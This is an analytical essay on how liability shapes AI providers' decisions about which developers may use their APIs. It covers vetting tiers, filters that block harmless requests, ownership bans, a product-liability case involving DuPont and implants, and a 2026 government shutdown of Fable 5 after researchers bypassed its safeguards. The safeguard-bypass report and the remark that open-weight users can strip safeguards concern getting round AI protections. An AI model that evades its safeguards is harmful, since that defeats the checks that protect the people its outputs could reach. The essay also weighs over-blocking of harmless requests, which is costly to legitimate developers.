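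Reviewing products in this way can catch a developer with an unlawful or careless plan, but it won't catch one who lies on the form or changes the system prompt after approval. The requirements also favour established firms. Individuals can't apply for the tier that allows offensive testing, such as attacking a client's system with permission. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work.

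Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier Mythos model. It also points out a commercial motive, since selective access lets the companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

### Refusing more requests

Stricter filters avoid the paperwork, but they burden everyone who sends a request that looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. At launch, Fable's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They would have affected a biology start-up more often, because Fable initially passed most biology requests to a weaker model.

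Liability would give a provider more reason to block requests, even when many of them are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are abusive, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 abusive requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If the provider earns one cent per request, blocking the harmless ones costs it about €100. If each abusive request would have cost it €100 in damages on average, the filter saves it €9,500. Most of the harm from wrongly blocked requests falls on the developers whose products stop working, and the provider has little reason to take that harm into account.

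Competition pushes providers to loosen restrictions, because annoyed customers can leave. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company changed its restrictions partly in response to customer feedback. Its newer cybersecurity filters block 60% fewer harmless requests, and developers may now use the public model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic still redirects requests for penetration testing and life-science research to weaker models.

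### Excluding regions and owners

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it doesn't sell, such as China. It had noticed companies getting around its regional ban through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two reasons: Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and such companies might use Claude to develop military applications or train competing models.

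The rule is easy to apply but blunt. A Singapore firm with a harmless homework app loses access if a Chinese parent owns 51% of it and may keep access if the parent owns 49%. An executive expected the change to cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), but that loss isn't evidence about liability. Anthropic mentions "legal, regulatory, and security risks" in general, which could include lawsuits, but the risks it describes in detail all concern governments, armies and rivals.

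Companies reserve their elaborate vetting for hacking and biology. If they imposed these restrictions mainly for fear of victims' lawsuits, one might expect the strictest checks on companion and image apps. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about their fear of being sued, so their silence doesn't prove that liability plays no part. But they give other reasons for these rules, so attributing the rules to liability would be a guess.

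### When the suppliers walked away

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies a case in which suppliers did leave because of lawsuits. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke apart and damaged bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had the money to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but it spent ten years and more than $40 million dealing with 651 lawsuits. Its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars.

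DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of those that stayed demanded indemnities. They also required proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them, which would exclude most five-person firms.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation using American medical device patents filed from 1985 to 1995. They compared implant technologies with other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could themselves explain a decline. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices.

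The loss of supplies is a more likely cause of that fall than patients' loss of confidence in implants, because patenting by American implant makers also fell relative to that of foreign makers, which had better access to foreign polymers. Patients' loss of confidence might still have caused some of the fall. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not noticeably decline, even at DuPont. The published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), reached the same conclusions.

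They explain the withdrawal with a simple model. A supplier sells a material that costs nothing to make. Buyers value it at anything from 0 to 1, spread evenly, after their own development costs. The supplier expects to lose *l* in liability on each unit, so at a price of *p* its profit is

(p − l)(1 − p),

which is highest when p = (1 + l) ÷ 2. Without liability, the price is 0.5 and half the buyers can afford it. If *l* is 0.4, the price rises to 0.7 and only 30% buy. If *l* is above 1, it exceeds what any buyer would pay, and the supplier leaves the market.

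The same calculation could lead the provider to exclude the five-person firm. Suppose the firm's app has a 1% chance each year of causing €2 million in losses. Under joint and several liability, the provider would bear €1.8 million of those losses after collecting the firm's €200,000, for an expected cost of about €18,000 a year. If the firm pays €1,000 a month for API access, the provider earns €12,000 a year from it and would do better without it.

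Congress responded to the implant shortage in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which shielded material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo call their analysis of the recovery illustrative, so it can't establish that the Act caused the recovery. They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

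### How far the comparison holds

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, because its harms are hard to predict and many of its developers are small enough to go bankrupt. But a model provider has much more control over how customers use its product than DuPont had, since DuPont couldn't monitor its polymer once it was in a patient's jaw.

Polymer sales for implants also brought suppliers only 0.005% as much revenue as other industries did. API access is one of a model provider's main products, so lawsuits are unlikely to drive providers out of the whole market. They might still stop serving companion apps or uninsured start-ups if those customers bring in little money and a lot of risk.

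The loss to society could be smaller too. Implant makers often had no other supplier, while a software developer can usually switch to another API. Most of the missing implants would presumably have helped patients, but an app that makes fake nudes has no comparable benefit.

Other research points to a milder effect. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which higher liability was associated with more research spending or more patenting on average. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they later found that lawsuits reduced new products in the affected medical device categories but not in others, and did not slow patenting. Liability seems to do the most collateral damage when it reaches a supplier shared by many industries, such as a foundation model provider.

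DuPont won its trials but left the market anyway, which is the most worrying detail for small developers. If an API provider could use a liability shield only after years of litigation, it might still stop serving small customers. But a shield as broad as the 1998 one would be hard to justify for API providers, because they have more control than suppliers like DuPont did.

### What each legal system encourages

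Chinese regulation steers lawful developers towards models that have already completed the national filing, because only apps built on those models qualify for the lighter registration. *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, which Sabio wrote for a company that sells compliance services, says a developer will probably need the full filing if it fine-tunes a model, runs an open-source model itself or uses an unfiled foreign one. Even the lighter route can take several weeks to several months. The developer also needs the model provider to supply evidence of the filing and help answer the regulator's questions, so a provider can keep a developer out by not cooperating. This pressure comes from the regulator and would exist even if no victim ever sued.

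A provider can exclude the whole EU market in its terms. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, if the provider clearly rules out use in the EU and a developer builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, the developer counts as the model's provider. The developer would then have to provide documentation and a summary of the training data for a model it didn't train. A small firm could hardly comply, so the exclusion would keep out law-abiding developers almost as well as a technical block, though developers of abusive apps would ignore it.

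Excluding EU use shifts duties under the AI Act, but it is less certain to protect the provider from victims' claims. The provider could argue under product liability law that it never put the model on the EU market. That argument would be weak if the provider knew that a customer served Europeans and kept accepting that customer's payments.

Ramakrishnan points out that the United States has few rules that apply before a model causes harm, so each company decides whom to screen. A developer that one provider rejects may find another with looser rules. Uncertainty about liability could make providers cautious, but the federal government's most dramatic intervention so far was not about compensation.

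On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement that followed as "a fragile truce". *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Identity checks burden honest customers, but a provider without them may have to shut out every customer to exclude a few.

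### Where the rejected customers go

Denying a misuser access to an API helps the victims only if the misuser gives up. The obvious alternative to the API is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its maker can't monitor requests or close accounts, and users can remove the safeguards.

OpenAI expected this problem when it launched its trusted access programme, predicting that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Anthropic's investigation of the Amazon report gives some indirect evidence. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has released earlier Kimi models for download. Blocking those requests on Fable would therefore not have kept the information from a determined attacker. However, the test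 covered only a few routine tasks, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor.

Nobody appears to have measured how many rejected API customers switch to open-weight models. The number probably depends on the type of misuse. Someone who needs the best hacking model can't get an equivalent elsewhere, so restricting access to it at least gives defenders some time. Fake nudes don't require the best model, and people were making them with downloadable image generators years ago.

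Switching to an open-weight model still takes some skill and money, which will put off casual misusers. A business that runs its own model also needs servers, payment services and perhaps an app store, and any of the companies that provide these can drop it. If screening drives an honest but careless start-up to an open-weight model, the start-up loses the filters and monitoring that came with the API and may not replace them.

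A provider has no financial reason to care where its rejected customers go. Suppose it turns away ten firms like the one in the invented case, each of which would have caused €2 million in losses, and six of them switch to an open-weight model. The provider avoids all €20 million of potential liability, but the victims still lose €12 million.

Those victims may also find it harder to get compensation. No model provider has logs of what the firms did, and the EU's product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Each firm's victims might then have only that firm's €200,000 to share.
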